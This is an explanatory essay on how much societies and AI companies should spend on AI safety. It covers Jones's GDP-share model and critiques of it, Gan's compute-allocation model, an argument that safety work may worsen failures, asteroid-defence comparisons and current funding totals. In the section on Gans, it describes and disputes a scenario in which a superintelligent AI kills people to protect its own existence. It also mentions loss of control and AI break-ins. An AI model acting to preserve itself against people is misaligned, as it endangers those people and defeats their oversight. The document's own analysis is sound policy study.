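In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an AI company that divides its computing power among research to make its systems more capable (initially 50%), safety research (5%) and serving customers (45%). Over 18 months, the company's systems advance from automating programming to surpassing the best human experts, and the danger of losing control of them grows. If the company shifts computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, so that customers receive 11.5% less service over the period than they otherwise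 would have, the probability of catastrophe in the model falls from 75% to 51%. If the probability starts at 25%, it falls to 14%.

In the model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, and multiplies the danger at every later moment by e^(−S). With 5% of computing power, S grows by about 0.086 a month, so a year's work brings it to 1.03 and cuts later danger by 64%. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated computing power, because the company learns from the models it already runs. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Customers could pay for a steady share of 14.77%, which would multiply the speed of learning by

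0.5 + 0.5 × √(14.77/5) ≈ 1.36.

Nearly tripling the computing power therefore speeds up learning by only 36%. Over 18 months the extra knowledge is 0.086 × 0.36 × 18 ≈ 0.56, which lowers the danger in the final month by about 43%. If safety research produced half as much knowledge per month, the same spending would lower it by about 24%. The benefit depends heavily on the 0.086 figure, which Gan did not measure.

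| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | 75% | Judgement of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group |
| Chance after a 12-month pause, used to set the 0.086 | 40% | The group's judgement about a stricter safety regime, which Gan treats as a pause |
| Learning that needs no dedicated computing power | Half | Assumption |
| Starting shares of computing power | 50%, 5%, 45% | Assumption |

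This also explains why the two headline results are similar. The falls from 75% to 51% and from 25% to 14% both cut the total danger, added up month by month, by a little under half. Gan assumed that a pause would reduce the danger by the same proportion in both cases, so starting from the lower figure is not an independent check on how well the research works.

Gan openly describes the numbers as a scenario built from risk judgements. The model assumes that safety spending works, so the fall from 75% to 51% is not evidence that it does. It is more useful for comparing ways to spend a given amount. For example, spending early does better in the model because early knowledge protects against everything that comes later. This result depends on knowledge keeping its value as systems grow more capable, an assumption that Gan relaxes in a separate exercise. Lindsey's account of written reasoning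 gives a reason to doubt it, because a method that worked on one generation of models may work less well on the next.

### Whether safety work can make the disaster worse

In Gan's main results, more safety research can only reduce the danger. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that it might increase the harm. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so it is kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now. The argument about AI has the same structure:

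1. A serious safety failure will happen at some point.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be.
3. Safety work raises the level of power we should expect AI to have reached when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

One argument concludes that we shouldn't do AI safety work. It is offered as a puzzle, and anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant is asked to say which premise is false. A failure, in this argument, is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. The argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean scalpels don't grow more dangerous.

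Suppose that without safety work the first failure would come in two years and kill 20,000 people, while with it the failure would come in ten years and kill two million. The work would then reduce expected deaths only if it also had a more than 99% chance of preventing the failure altogether.

Safety spending may create a problem related to moral hazard. Just as an insured household may take less care, an AI company may build more powerful systems because its safeguards seem to be working, even though it would share in the disaster if they failed. In both cases, the change in behaviour offsets some of the benefit of the protection. If safety work halves the chance of a failure, but the company responds by building systems whose failure would do twice the damage, the expected loss stays the same.

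An optimist would deny the first premise and hope that safety improves faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety is much harder to achieve than destruction, just as hitting the centre of a dartboard is harder than hitting the board. If AI systems improved the safeguards, the balance between safety and danger would still fluctuate, and one period when danger was ahead could lead to destruction.

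These are good reasons to expect a failure eventually, but a budget covers a few years. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne explain in *AI Survival Stories* that they are considering failures over thousands of years. At the household's 0.1% yearly risk, a house would have a 95% chance of burning down within 3,000 years, but its owners would still be right to replace bad wiring. Delaying a failure is a benefit unless the eventual loss grows quickly in the meantime. Cappelen and colleagues accept that if there is a maximum amount of damage, their argument that later failures are worse holds only until a failure might do that much damage. Once AI could kill everyone, further delay would not raise the death toll, although they suggest that there could be fates worse than extinction.

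The third premise assumes that safety work is what lets AI become more powerful. One commenter on *AI safety a climb to armageddon*, an online post of the paper's abstract, replied that people seem to be rushing ahead without any promising method of alignment. If competition sets the pace, withholding safety work won't stop AI from becoming more powerful. Another commenter objected that the main safety measure some campaigners want is a pause, which would hold AI back. The argument gives no reason to oppose a pause, and Cappelen and colleagues mention a ban on some AI research as a possible consequence of their view.

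Some safety work also makes failures less harmful. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such measures could keep up with very powerful AI, but they do not object to developing an antiviral drug against a virus that an AI is about to spread. In their climbing analogy, they also concede that fixing handles to the cliff might be a great idea even if the handles helped the climber go higher, because she could grab them as she fell.

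The most serious weakness is that the argument counts only the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues themselves discuss a version of this objection, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. Only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack bigger, yet 2,000 fewer people die. They reply that the real case is less certain, because an early disaster might frighten people into preventing later ones, and they agree that the overall effect is complicated.

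A small early failure can prevent a larger one only if it changes what people do. The break-ins of 2026 are a mild test of this, since they killed no one. Anthropic improved its containment and monitoring afterwards and went on to release more capable models, which suggests that developers respond to a small failure by fixing the immediate problem and continuing. A failure that killed 10,000 people might bring a stronger response, but letting one happen in the hope of that response would be a gamble with those lives.

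The argument is still useful for asking whether a company would build and release the same systems without a given project. If it would, the project isn't raising the stakes. But if the company is holding back a model until its jailbreak defences are good enough, paying for better defences also brings the release forward, and the funder should weigh the dangers of the released model against the benefit.

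## Calculating how much to spend

Jones's model uses the value of life, the probability of catastrophe and the effectiveness of spending to calculate how much to spend each year. He released it as a draft in January 2025 and as a working paper in March, then published it as a book chapter. The draft and the working paper give the same figures, but the claims became more cautious. In the draft, he wrote that spending at least 1.8% of GDP "is likely optimal", and in March he changed this to "could be optimal". In the chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), he wrote only that spending at least 1% of GDP a year "can be justified" in most of the scenarios he considered.

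### The rule for choosing a sum

The model follows one typical person who has income y, spends x of it on AI safety and consumes the rest, c. After a period of T years, humanity either survives or goes extinct. The chance of extinction, δ, falls as x rises. The person cares only about their own life and chooses x to make this as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ) × βV

Here u(c) is the well-being that consumption brings now, V is the well-being the person can expect from the rest of life if they survive, and β discounts V slightly because it comes later.

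A homeowner hiring an electrician by the hour should stop when another hour costs more than the extra safety is worth. The same reasoning gives the best x. Another dollar spent on safety costs u′(c), the well-being that the dollar would have brought if consumed. It also lowers the chance of extinction by a small amount, −δ′(x). At the best sum, the cost and the benefit are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

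Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by c × u′(c) gives a formula in shares of income:

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

In this formula, s is the share of income spent on safety, and δ is the risk that remains. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The last term, v, is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. At $10 million per statistical life and average US consumption of $56,000 a year, v is about 180.

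For his minimum case, Jones takes the risk to be 1% and η to be 0.01. That is a weak effect, since doubling the safety budget would lower a 1% risk to only about 0.993%. The formula then gives

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

*Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, by Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, restates the rule in dollars. Someone who values their life at $10 million should keep spending as long as each extra dollar lowers their risk of death by at least one in 10 million. The minimum case comes to 0.01 × 1% × $10 million, or $1,000 per person. Lashkari put two question marks above the step that uses 0.01. Jones calls 0.01 plausible but gives no data for it.

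### What the money buys

The value of η depends on how much people already spend, so the full model replaces it with a curve that links spending to risk. The curve can be written as

risk = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ × (1 − ξ)^(s × T)]

| Symbol | Meaning | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | Chance of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| φ | Share of that risk that unlimited spending could remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
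| ξ | Share of the removable risk that one whole year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| T | Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| V | Value of remaining life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |

At baseline, spending an entire year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP would lower it to 0.625%. No amount of spending could bring it below 0.5%. Nobody has measured φ or ξ, so Jones gives them wide ranges.

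He also assumes the stronger dislike of poverty used earlier, with utility based on minus one divided by consumption, and marks down the future by 1% a year. He places no value on people who are not yet born. A 40-year-old with 40 years to live would have 30 left when the danger arrived, so he scales the 180 years of consumption down to about 122. The best share of income then solves

1/(1 − s)² = 0.5 × 1% × 6.93 × 122 × 0.5^(10s)

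The left-hand side is the value of a dollar to someone who has given up the share s, relative to its value today. On the right-hand side, 0.5 × 1% is the removable risk, and 6.93 (10 years times the natural logarithm of 2) is how fast spending initially removes it. The final term shrinks as the most productive spending is used up. Both sides equal about 1.41 when s is 15.8%.

### The results

The table gives the best share of GDP to spend each year in Jones's model, changing one assumption at a time.

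| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
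| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% |
| Value of life of $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective safety methods don't always justify a bigger budget. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk, the best share of GDP to spend is 12.5%, lower than at baseline, because a smaller budget removes most of that risk. If it would remove only 20%, the best share is also lower than at baseline, because each dollar removes less risk.

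In the last row, the future consists of one generation the size of today's population, with each life worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old today. This gives the future little weight compared with longtermism, yet it nearly doubles the sum.

The 10 million simulations draw every value in the first table at random from its range. The best share of GDP to spend averages 8.1%. It is zero in 33.1% of the runs and at least 1% in 65.1%. Counting one future generation raises the average to 18.4%, and letting the initial risk range up to 10% raises it to 20.7%.

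Each run calculates the best budget for someone who knows the risk and the effectiveness exactly, but a government has to choose one budget before it knows either. The 8.1% average is therefore not necessarily what a government should spend.

### When to spend nothing

The rule also shows when even the first dollar is a waste. With no spending yet, a dollar is worth exactly a dollar, so the person should spend nothing if the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones simplifies this to

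ξ × T × WTP < 1

where WTP is the willingness to pay for removing all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. At baseline, half of a 1% risk is removable, and the remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption, so WTP is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6. The left-hand side is then

0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3,

and spending is worthwhile. If the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, WTP falls to 0.06 and the left-hand side to 0.3, so the best sum is zero. The same happens if the baseline risk stays at 1% but spending is one-fifth as effective, which gives 0.6.

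The simplification replaces the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, with 0.5. The exact value gives about 4.2 and 0.42 for the two cases, which doesn't change either conclusion. For someone with a low estimate of the risk, the condition is the most useful part of the model, because it shows that a positive probability of an enormous loss doesn't justify spending unless the money lowers the risk by enough.

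### A problem with the yearly figures

The baseline level of spending is more than the reduction in risk is worth, if a statistical life is valued at $10 million. Giving up 15.8% of income every year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years' income. The model treats income as equal to consumption, so at $56,000 a year that is about $88,000. The spending lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%, a reduction worth about $33,000.

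The model seems to use inconsistent units of time. Its benefit includes the risk reduction from ten years of spending, since T appears in the exponent of the risk curve. But it measures the value of life in years of consumption and compares it with the cost of giving up the share for a single year. Giving up the share for ten years would cost ten times as much. Treating the 15.8% as a one-off payment doesn't solve the problem, because the payment would be about $8,800 but would lower the risk by only about 0.05 percentage points, which is worth about $5,200.

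Jones avoids the problem in his earlier rough calculation, which spreads the $100,000 over 20 years and so justifies spending about 5% of GDP a year to remove the whole risk. In the model's baseline, spending is three times as high and removes only a third of the risk.

Charging the person for all ten years removes T from the break-even condition, and the baseline figure falls from 3 to 0.3. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, which is worth only about 30% of a year's GDP, since removing all of it is worth 60%. The best share of GDP to spend then falls to zero in every row of the results table except the last, which counts one future generation and falls from 29.5% to about 4.9%.

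The simulation results change as well. On average across the ranges Jones chose, the first dollar spent buys about 52 cents' worth of safety for people alive today. That rises to about $2.04 if one future generation is also counted, and to about $2.62 if the initial risk can be as high as 10%. Jones repeated the original results in slides from August 2025.

With a 1% risk and its guesses about effectiveness, the model doesn't justify large sums on purely selfish grounds, though this doesn't show that AI safety spending is a waste. A higher risk gives a very different answer. With a ten-year horizon, charging for every year has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so the model's answers of 15.8% for a 1% risk and 8.3% for a 0.5% risk are right for risks of 10% and 5% respectively. The break-even risk is about 2.4% over the decade.

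Jones calls his 1% risk estimate conservative, and cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. People who trust that survey can still use the model to defend spending 8% of GDP, but those who doubt such estimates, or prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100, can't unless they think safety work is much more effective than the model assumes.

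The minimum case changes less. The $1,000 per person is the total for the whole period, so over ten years it comes to $100 a year, or about 0.18% of consumption. For 340 million Americans, that is about $34 billion a year.

### Paying to remove the risk entirely

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) ask what share of consumption people would give up every year, forever, to be certain that advanced AI would not wipe them out. They imagine an AI that takes over the economy's main decisions and raises growth to perhaps 30% a year. They compare a future in which this AI shares human goals and everyone is safe with one in which there is some chance that it does not and that humanity goes extinct immediately.

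Under logarithmic utility, with the future marked down by 3% a year, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption each year to remove a 10% risk. The arithmetic is short. The well-being at stake, expressed as a constant yearly amount, is the logarithm of today's consumption, about 10.76, plus the growth rate divided by the discount rate, 30%/3% = 10. The share they would pay is

1 − e^(−10% × 20.76) ≈ 87.5%.

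The figure is less implausible than it looks because it assumes growth so fast that someone who gave up 87.5% of their consumption would be back at today's level in about seven years. The same settings give about 25% when the dangers are much smaller, with a 1% chance of immediate extinction followed by a 1% chance of extinction 50 years later. If growth stayed at its usual 1.75% a year, the same formula would give about 10.7% for removing a 1% risk of immediate extinction.

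Greater risk aversion raises the willingness to pay to nearly 100%. It also affects whether people would want such an AI at all. With logarithmic utility and the same growth, Growiec and Prettner find that a planner acting for everyone would accept a 45% risk of immediate extinction in exchange for the faster growth. With the somewhat stronger risk aversion they prefer, the planner would accept only a 0.28% risk, because even unlimited wealth would then add only a limited amount of well-being. They call the result "extremely sensitive" to risk aversion.

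Growiec and Prettner conclude that underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal", because governments and companies spend far less than people would be willing to pay. But their comparison leaves out how much the spending would reduce the risk. Their percentages, like the household's $804, are what people would pay to eliminate the risk entirely. If no known method lowered the risk, the right budget would be zero even if people were willing to give up 87.5% of consumption.

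### Counting people in other countries

The person in Jones's model doesn't care about anybody else. A later extension adds some concern for strangers, measured by how much consumption countries give up for foreign aid that saves lives. The typical person in the extension divides income among their own consumption, this aid, and AI safety. AI safety protects about eight billion people at once, so adding this concern raises spending on it in the minimum case from 1.8% of GDP to about 4%.

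The argument from consistency is good because it only asks people to apply a value they already act on. The size of the increase is harder to accept for a large country. At $10 million each, 340 million American lives are worth $3.4 quadrillion. Counting foreign lives would double the benefit of lowering the risk only if Americans valued each one at more than $400,000. Some aid programmes save a life for about $5,000, and a country that valued foreign lives at $400,000 would presumably fund many more. A country of 10 million people would need to value each foreign life at only about $12,000, so the doubling is more believable there. Defenders of counting foreign lives reply that aid budgets understate how much people care about strangers.

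Aid budgets also change with politics. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on who should receive humanitarian aid, cites OECD figures showing that aid from the rich donor countries in the OECD's Development Assistance Committee fell by 23.1% in real terms in 2025, to $174.3 billion, or 0.26% of their national income. If concern for strangers is proportional to aid, the extension's 4% would fall to about 3.5%, although AI has become no less dangerous to people abroad. The extension also has the same problem with units of time as the 1.8% it starts from. Spread over ten years, 4% becomes about 0.4% a year.

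### Costs that are not in the budget

These calculations all assume that a country can buy safety while AI development continues unchanged. Lashkari doubts that the two can be separated, because most of the proposals for reducing catastrophic risk in a 2024 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues would also affect how companies develop AI. If safety requires slower development, the main harm may be the delay of new medicines and other benefits, which no safety budget includes. Lashkari also put US investment in AI at about 1% of GDP at the time, so spending 15.8% of GDP on safety would have meant spending about sixteen times as much on making AI safe as on building it.

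Gan, whose model of an AI company's computing power appeared earlier, measures how much service customers lose because of safety work. The way to do more safety research with the smallest loss depends on whether customers can use the company's computing power as soon as it is no longer needed to develop more capable systems. If they can, delaying that development makes them lose a lot of service, so it is better to take computing power from customers now. If they can't, they lose less when the company takes it from the research that makes systems more capable.

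The answer also depends on how the company already divides its computing power. When capability research takes more than about 64% of it, cutting that research is cheaper even if customers could use all the computing power this frees. Gan notes that, according to its 2026 accounts, one leading company devoted at least 73% of its spending on computing power to uses other than serving paying customers. Much of that company's safety money could come from its existing research budget, and a regulator could require this without raising a tax.

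### Whether the premium is modest

The sums Jones reports are large. The baseline result is more than seven times the 2.09% of median income that homeowners insurance cost in 2022. The best amount to spend was above zero but below 1% of GDP in fewer than 2% of the main simulations.

The reason is that in the model, every early dollar lowers the risk by nearly the same amount, so if the first dollar is worth spending, the next several hundred billion usually are too. A homeowner, by contrast, can buy a $20 smoke alarm before considering a $20,000 sprinkler system, and the alarm may provide much of the protection. Real safety work probably has some equivalents of the smoke alarm, such as fixing known security holes at AI companies, and these could justify a small budget even where the model's best budget is zero.

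A household's premium is small mostly because the loss is small by comparison. A 1% chance of extinction over ten years is about 0.1% a year, the same as the household's chance of losing its house, for which the fair premium was $400. Removing the whole extinction risk would be worth

0.1% × $10 million = $10,000

a year to each person, or $40,000 to a family of four. The probability is the same, but the loss is 25 times as large for one person and 100 times as large for the family. The house is worth about five years of the median household's income, while a life at $10 million is worth 180 years of consumption. Risk aversion doesn't explain the difference, because the value of a statistical life already includes it. Anyone who finds the sum absurd should therefore look first at the $10 million. Halving it halves what people would pay, but it would still leave the loss more than twelve times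 as large as the house.

The $10,000 is the price of removing the entire risk, which no realistic budget does. The table shows how much of the risk a proposed sum has to remove to be worth the money. The calculations use an income of $85,000 per person, with the sum paid every year for ten years and only people alive today counted.

| Yearly sum per person | Share of GDP | If the ten-year risk is 0.1% | If it is 1% | If it is 10% |
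|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8.50 | 0.01% | 0.85% | 0.085% | 0.0085% |
| $85 | 0.1% | 8.5% | 0.85% | 0.085% |
| $850 | 1% | 85% | 8.5% | 0.85% |
| $6,900 | 8.1% | More than all of it | 69% | 6.9% |
| $13,400 | 15.8% | More than all of it | More than all of it | 13.4% |

The bottom rows somewhat overstate the case for large budgets, because people who gave up that much income would feel the loss of each further dollar more. For the smaller sums, the table is close to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Spending 1% of GDP a year against a 1% risk is worthwhile if it lowers the risk to about 0.915%. In his August 2025 slides, Jones called it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion a year. That sum only needs to lower a 1% risk to about 0.97%, so it is much easier to defend than spending 8% or 15.8% of GDP.

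A speaker who calls the spending "modest" should propose an amount from the top two rows. At $85 a year per person, a family of four would pay $340. That is more than the expected fire loss of about $202 behind a typical home policy, but well below the $1,600 average premium for the whole policy. If the risk is 1%, the speaker has to argue that the work removes at least 1/118 of it to justify the payment. If the risk is 0.1%, the work has to remove about 1/12 of it, and a sceptic could reasonably ask for evidence that it does.

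## Comparing the sum with what is paid against other rare disasters

A household advised to spend $8,000 a year on fire precautions would compare that with what its neighbours spend. If they spend $800 on similar houses, either the advice is wrong or the neighbours are taking too much risk. The same check applies to Jones's figures. If a method gives a sum far above what societies spend to guard against similar dangers, either the method is wrong or societies are spending too little.

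Fire protection, which costs about 1.4% of US GDP, is a poor comparison because fires happen every day and people can see what the money does. Jones uses Covid instead, estimating that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP, mostly in lost economic activity, to address a mortality risk of around 0.3%. That is about 13 years of income for each life at stake, or $1.1 million at today's $85,000 a year. The measures prevented only some of the deaths, so the cost per life saved was higher, but the comparison doesn't clearly support a value of $10 million per life. Jones concedes that there is little sense that 4% was the right amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he calculated that society would have given up 28% of GDP to avoid a death rate of 0.44%.

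Covid differs from AI in another way. People who stayed at home protected themselves first, and governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first, but a country that prevents an extinction protects everybody, including countries that paid nothing. In *Existential AI risk*, the Yale economist Judith Chevalier (2025) therefore looked at asteroids, which could also kill everyone. No country can defend only itself against them.

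### What the United States pays against asteroids

In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of the near-Earth objects 140 metres or more across by 2020, but provided little money at first. Serious work on deflecting asteroids began in 2015. In 2022 NASA's DART mission changed the path of a harmless asteroid big enough to destroy a city.

NASA's planners put the chance of a local impact with mass casualties at about one in 20,000 a year, and of an impact that might collapse civilisation at about one in 700,000 a year. The United States covers about 2% of the Earth's surface, so Chevalier adds 2% of the first figure to the second:

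2% × 1/20,000 + 1/700,000 ≈ 2.4 in a million a year.

She guesses that NASA's work has permanently halved this risk. Over ten years, the period Jones uses, the reduction is 1.2 in 100,000. For 340 million Americans, that comes to about 4,080 expected deaths avoided. The programme cost at most about $3 billion, so

$3 billion ÷ 4,080 ≈ $0.75 million per life.

Jones's method would use $7.5 million here, presumably to allow for the ten years before the danger arrives. On these figures, the United States valued its citizens' lives at a tenth of what the method assumes.

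Some of the gap comes from how Chevalier counts deaths. She treats an asteroid that destroys one American city as if it killed all 340 million Americans. Counting only the civilisation-threatening impacts raises the implied value to about $1.2 million. Even those impacts might not kill everyone, and if they killed one American in six, the implied value would be about $7.4 million and the gap would almost vanish. Counting the benefits beyond ten years would lower the value. The $0.75 million figure could therefore easily be several times too high or too low.

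A low price per life also doesn't prove that the buyer values life little. Someone living alone who buys a $20 smoke alarm that halves a one-in-87,000 yearly risk of death for ten years pays about $350,000 per statistical life. That doesn't mean they value their life at only $350,000, because the alarm was a bargain and a second one would add little. Chevalier avoids this problem by assuming that another dollar of asteroid defence would have bought as much safety as the dollars already spent. She says that this assumption may be too generous, and that correcting it would raise the implied value. She still thinks spending is probably low by the standard that agencies use for road or air safety.

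### Whether the method or the societies are wrong

Chevalier suggests that people may see extinction as less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths. Jones has to assume that the two are equally bad, because the value of a statistical life comes from risks that leave nearly everyone else alive. If the asteroid budget shows what people think, removing a 1% risk of extinction is worth about $7,500 to each American instead of $75,000. Over ten years that is $750 a year, a little under 1% of income, and spending that much is worthwhile only if it removes the whole risk.

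A defender of the larger sum can reply that nobody in Jones's model has to judge extinction as an event. Each person pays to protect their own life, which they would lose whether an asteroid or a road accident killed them. The objection assumes that people mind their own deaths less when everyone else dies too. They might mind less if part of what they pay for road safety is meant to spare their families grief and poverty. But parents would also pay to save their children, who would die with them in an extinction.

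The method may have another weakness, since much of the evidence for the value of a statistical life comes from the extra pay for dangerous jobs. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, accepts the economist Peter Dorman's argument that this evidence doesn't show workers demanding more pay for deadlier jobs. If Dorman is right, the $10 million is less certain but not necessarily too high, because a worker who takes a dangerous job for no extra pay may have had no better offer.

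Chevalier's second explanation is that the public can't judge very small probabilities, so voters put little pressure on governments to spend more. In a 2023 Pew survey, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence, and 60% called it a top priority. The 2025 budget was about $300 million, or around $3.50 for a family of four. Few of those 60% could have said whether that was too little. If people can't judge this, we can't infer from the low budget how much they value their lives.

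This problem is worse for AI because nobody can track an AI catastrophe the way astronomers can track an asteroid until they know whether it will hit. In February 2025, astronomers put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would strike the Earth at 3%, and they later ruled it out as a threat. Chevalier reported in September 2025 that Congress and the president had kept up planetary defence in the 2026 budgets while reducing spending on AI risk. A defender can point out that voters don't judge the risks of road barriers either, since agencies do it for them using the value of a statistical life. Shulman and Thornley rest their case for preventing catastrophes on the same standard analysis. On this view, the societies are wrong because they don't meet the standard they apply to their own roads.

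Chevalier also blames countries that rely on others to pay. The European Space Agency spent about $398 million on Hera, a mission launched in 2024 to inspect the result of DART. Chevalier's generous estimate of European spending is $193 million a year, which per person is about half of what the United States spends. Other countries spend almost nothing, so the world spends about six cents per person a year.

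This explains why Belgium or Brazil doesn't fund asteroid defence, but it explains the American budget less well. The $0.75 million figure already excludes foreign lives, and the United States had little reason to expect anyone else to pay for the work. A country looking after only its own citizens should have kept spending until saving the next life cost $7.5 million.

Other countries' responses could make AI spending less effective, a problem that asteroid defense doesn't have. If the United States pays for alignment research, others can use the results for free without making them less valuable. But if it slows its own AI development, poorer countries that badly want growth may speed theirs up and cancel some of the benefit. This favors spending on research that others can copy, and reaching international agreements before any country accepts costly limits. Chevalier agrees that society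 should invest significantly against AI risk, but points out that sums like Jones's require a far greater sacrifice than countries have ever made against asteroids.

### Safer cars and slower AI

People seem willing to pay much more for safety when they buy cars. The University of Michigan economist Justin Wolfers made that comparison in a September 2026 newsletter post, *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?* Suppose a buyer pays $1,000 for equipment that lowers the chance of dying in the car by one in 10,000. That buyer values their life at $10 million or more, and should be willing to pay another $1,000 to lower the risk of dying in an AI catastrophe from 1% to 0.99%. If every American paid that second $1,000 over ten years, the total would be $34 billion a year.

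Car buyers get the protection they pay for whatever their neighbours do, and they can judge from crash tests roughly how well the equipment works. Someone paying toward AI safety has neither advantage. US law has required front airbags in new cars since the late 1990s, and regulators use the value of a statistical life to justify such rules. The price of an airbag therefore partly reflects that value and is not fully independent evidence for it.

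In a follow-up post, *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, Wolfers (2026) answers the objection that the US economy has too much riding on AI to slow down. Wolfers argues that the investment so far amounts to only a year or two of GDP growth, while the possible gains and losses from AI run to quadrillions or quintillions of dollars. Eight billion lives valued at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion. Reaching quintillions would also require counting future generations or enormous growth.

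Comparing sums by their number of zeros is a good reply to someone who wants to protect money already invested, but setting a budget also requires a probability and an estimate of what the spending achieves. Wolfers puts the benefits of AI on the same enormous scale, so a policy that delays them would also have a very large cost.

Wolfers was asked whether AI safety could work like an airbag, which doesn't change how the car drives. Joshua Gans, a University of Toronto economist (not the Gan who modelled computing power), thinks that for superintelligence it currently can't. In his account of the conference where Jones and Chevalier presented, he writes that the only known way to deal with the danger is to slow AI improvement dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. If he is right that no other method works, paying researchers $100 billion a year would buy very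 little safety, and the right safety budget could be close to zero even for someone who accepts Jones's values and probabilities.

Gans also treats AI's usefulness as evidence against the scenario he is criticising, in which a superintelligent AI kills everyone because it thinks people threaten its existence. He argues that people have no reason to threaten something so useful, so the AI has no reason to kill them. He concludes that AI would have to stop being economically valuable before this could happen, and that the more serious risks come earlier, when malicious people can use powerful AI.

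That argument covers only one motive and leaves out the AI that Jones said might wipe out humanity without malice. People also threaten particular AI systems all the time while still valuing AI. Companies retire models when better ones arrive, and a government might shut down a profitable system after an accident. Gans's claim that slowing down is the only known way to lower the risk is also too strong if jailbreak defences, monitoring and alignment research lower it even slightly. His doubt still applies to the larger budgets, which rest on the assumption that research spending will keep lowering the risk at a scale nobody has tried.

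### What AI safety receives now

No published total of spending on AI safety covers governments, charities and companies together. Governments spread their spending over testing institutes, research grants and security agencies. Companies would have to decide what counts, because a filter that blocks requests about weapons protects the company's reputation as well as the public. The charities' figures are the clearest, and they are rising quickly.

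| What is counted | Amount |
|---|---|
| Worldwide AI safety spending in 2024, by one estimate | Just over $100 million |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors: rise in its published total, end of 2025 to June 2026 | $177 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures, planned for 2026 | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, planned for 2026 | $20–40 million |

The 2026 figures come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running online list of donors. They leave out the two funders that may matter most, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the OpenAI Foundation. The bulletin's compiler expects Coefficient Giving to more than double its 2025 donations and the OpenAI Foundation to start giving a lot. If Longview keeps giving at its current pace, the three funders in the table will give nearly $500 million this year, and the charitable total could plausibly reach $1 billion.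 Some of that total may be double-counted, since an adviser and a donor can both report the same grant.

The 2024 estimate of $100 million comes from *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, by the pseudonymous Impatient_Longtermist (2025), where an OOM is a factor of ten. It compares the estimate with Jones's results and concludes that the United States alone should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. The comparison is probably unfair, because $100 million seems too small to include the companies' own safety teams. US investment in AI was about 1% of GDP, roughly $300 billion a year, when Lashkari discussed Jones's paper. If companies put 5% of that into safety, the same share that Gan assumed for computing power, they would be spending about $15 billion a year, far more than all the charities, though their actual share could be much lower.

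Even $15 billion is less than half of Jones's minimum case, which is $34 billion a year when spread over ten years, and about a twentieth of the 1% of GDP he recommends. Donors could not make up the shortfall from 1% of GDP. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, starts from Nan Ransohoff's estimate that philanthropists might have $37 billion to $100 billion a year to spend on all causes, and only part of that would reach AI safety.

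The insiders interviewed in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) doubt that the race for AI supremacy can be reconciled with safety, and according to the headline, $7 trillion is "on the line". That isn't a yearly sum, so it isn't comparable to a yearly safety budget, but it suggests how strongly companies will resist anything that slows them down.

The asteroid figure helps show which budgets depend on a high value of life. The table shows what share of a 1% extinction risk each budget would have to remove to be worth its cost, if Americans paid it every year for ten years and counted only their own lives.

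| Yearly budget | Per person | Share to remove, at $10 million per life | Share to remove, at $0.75 million per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $3 | 0.03% | 0.4% |
| $34 billion | $100 | 1% | 13% |
| $100 billion | $294 | 3% | 39% |
| 1% of GDP | $850 | 8.5% | More than all of it |

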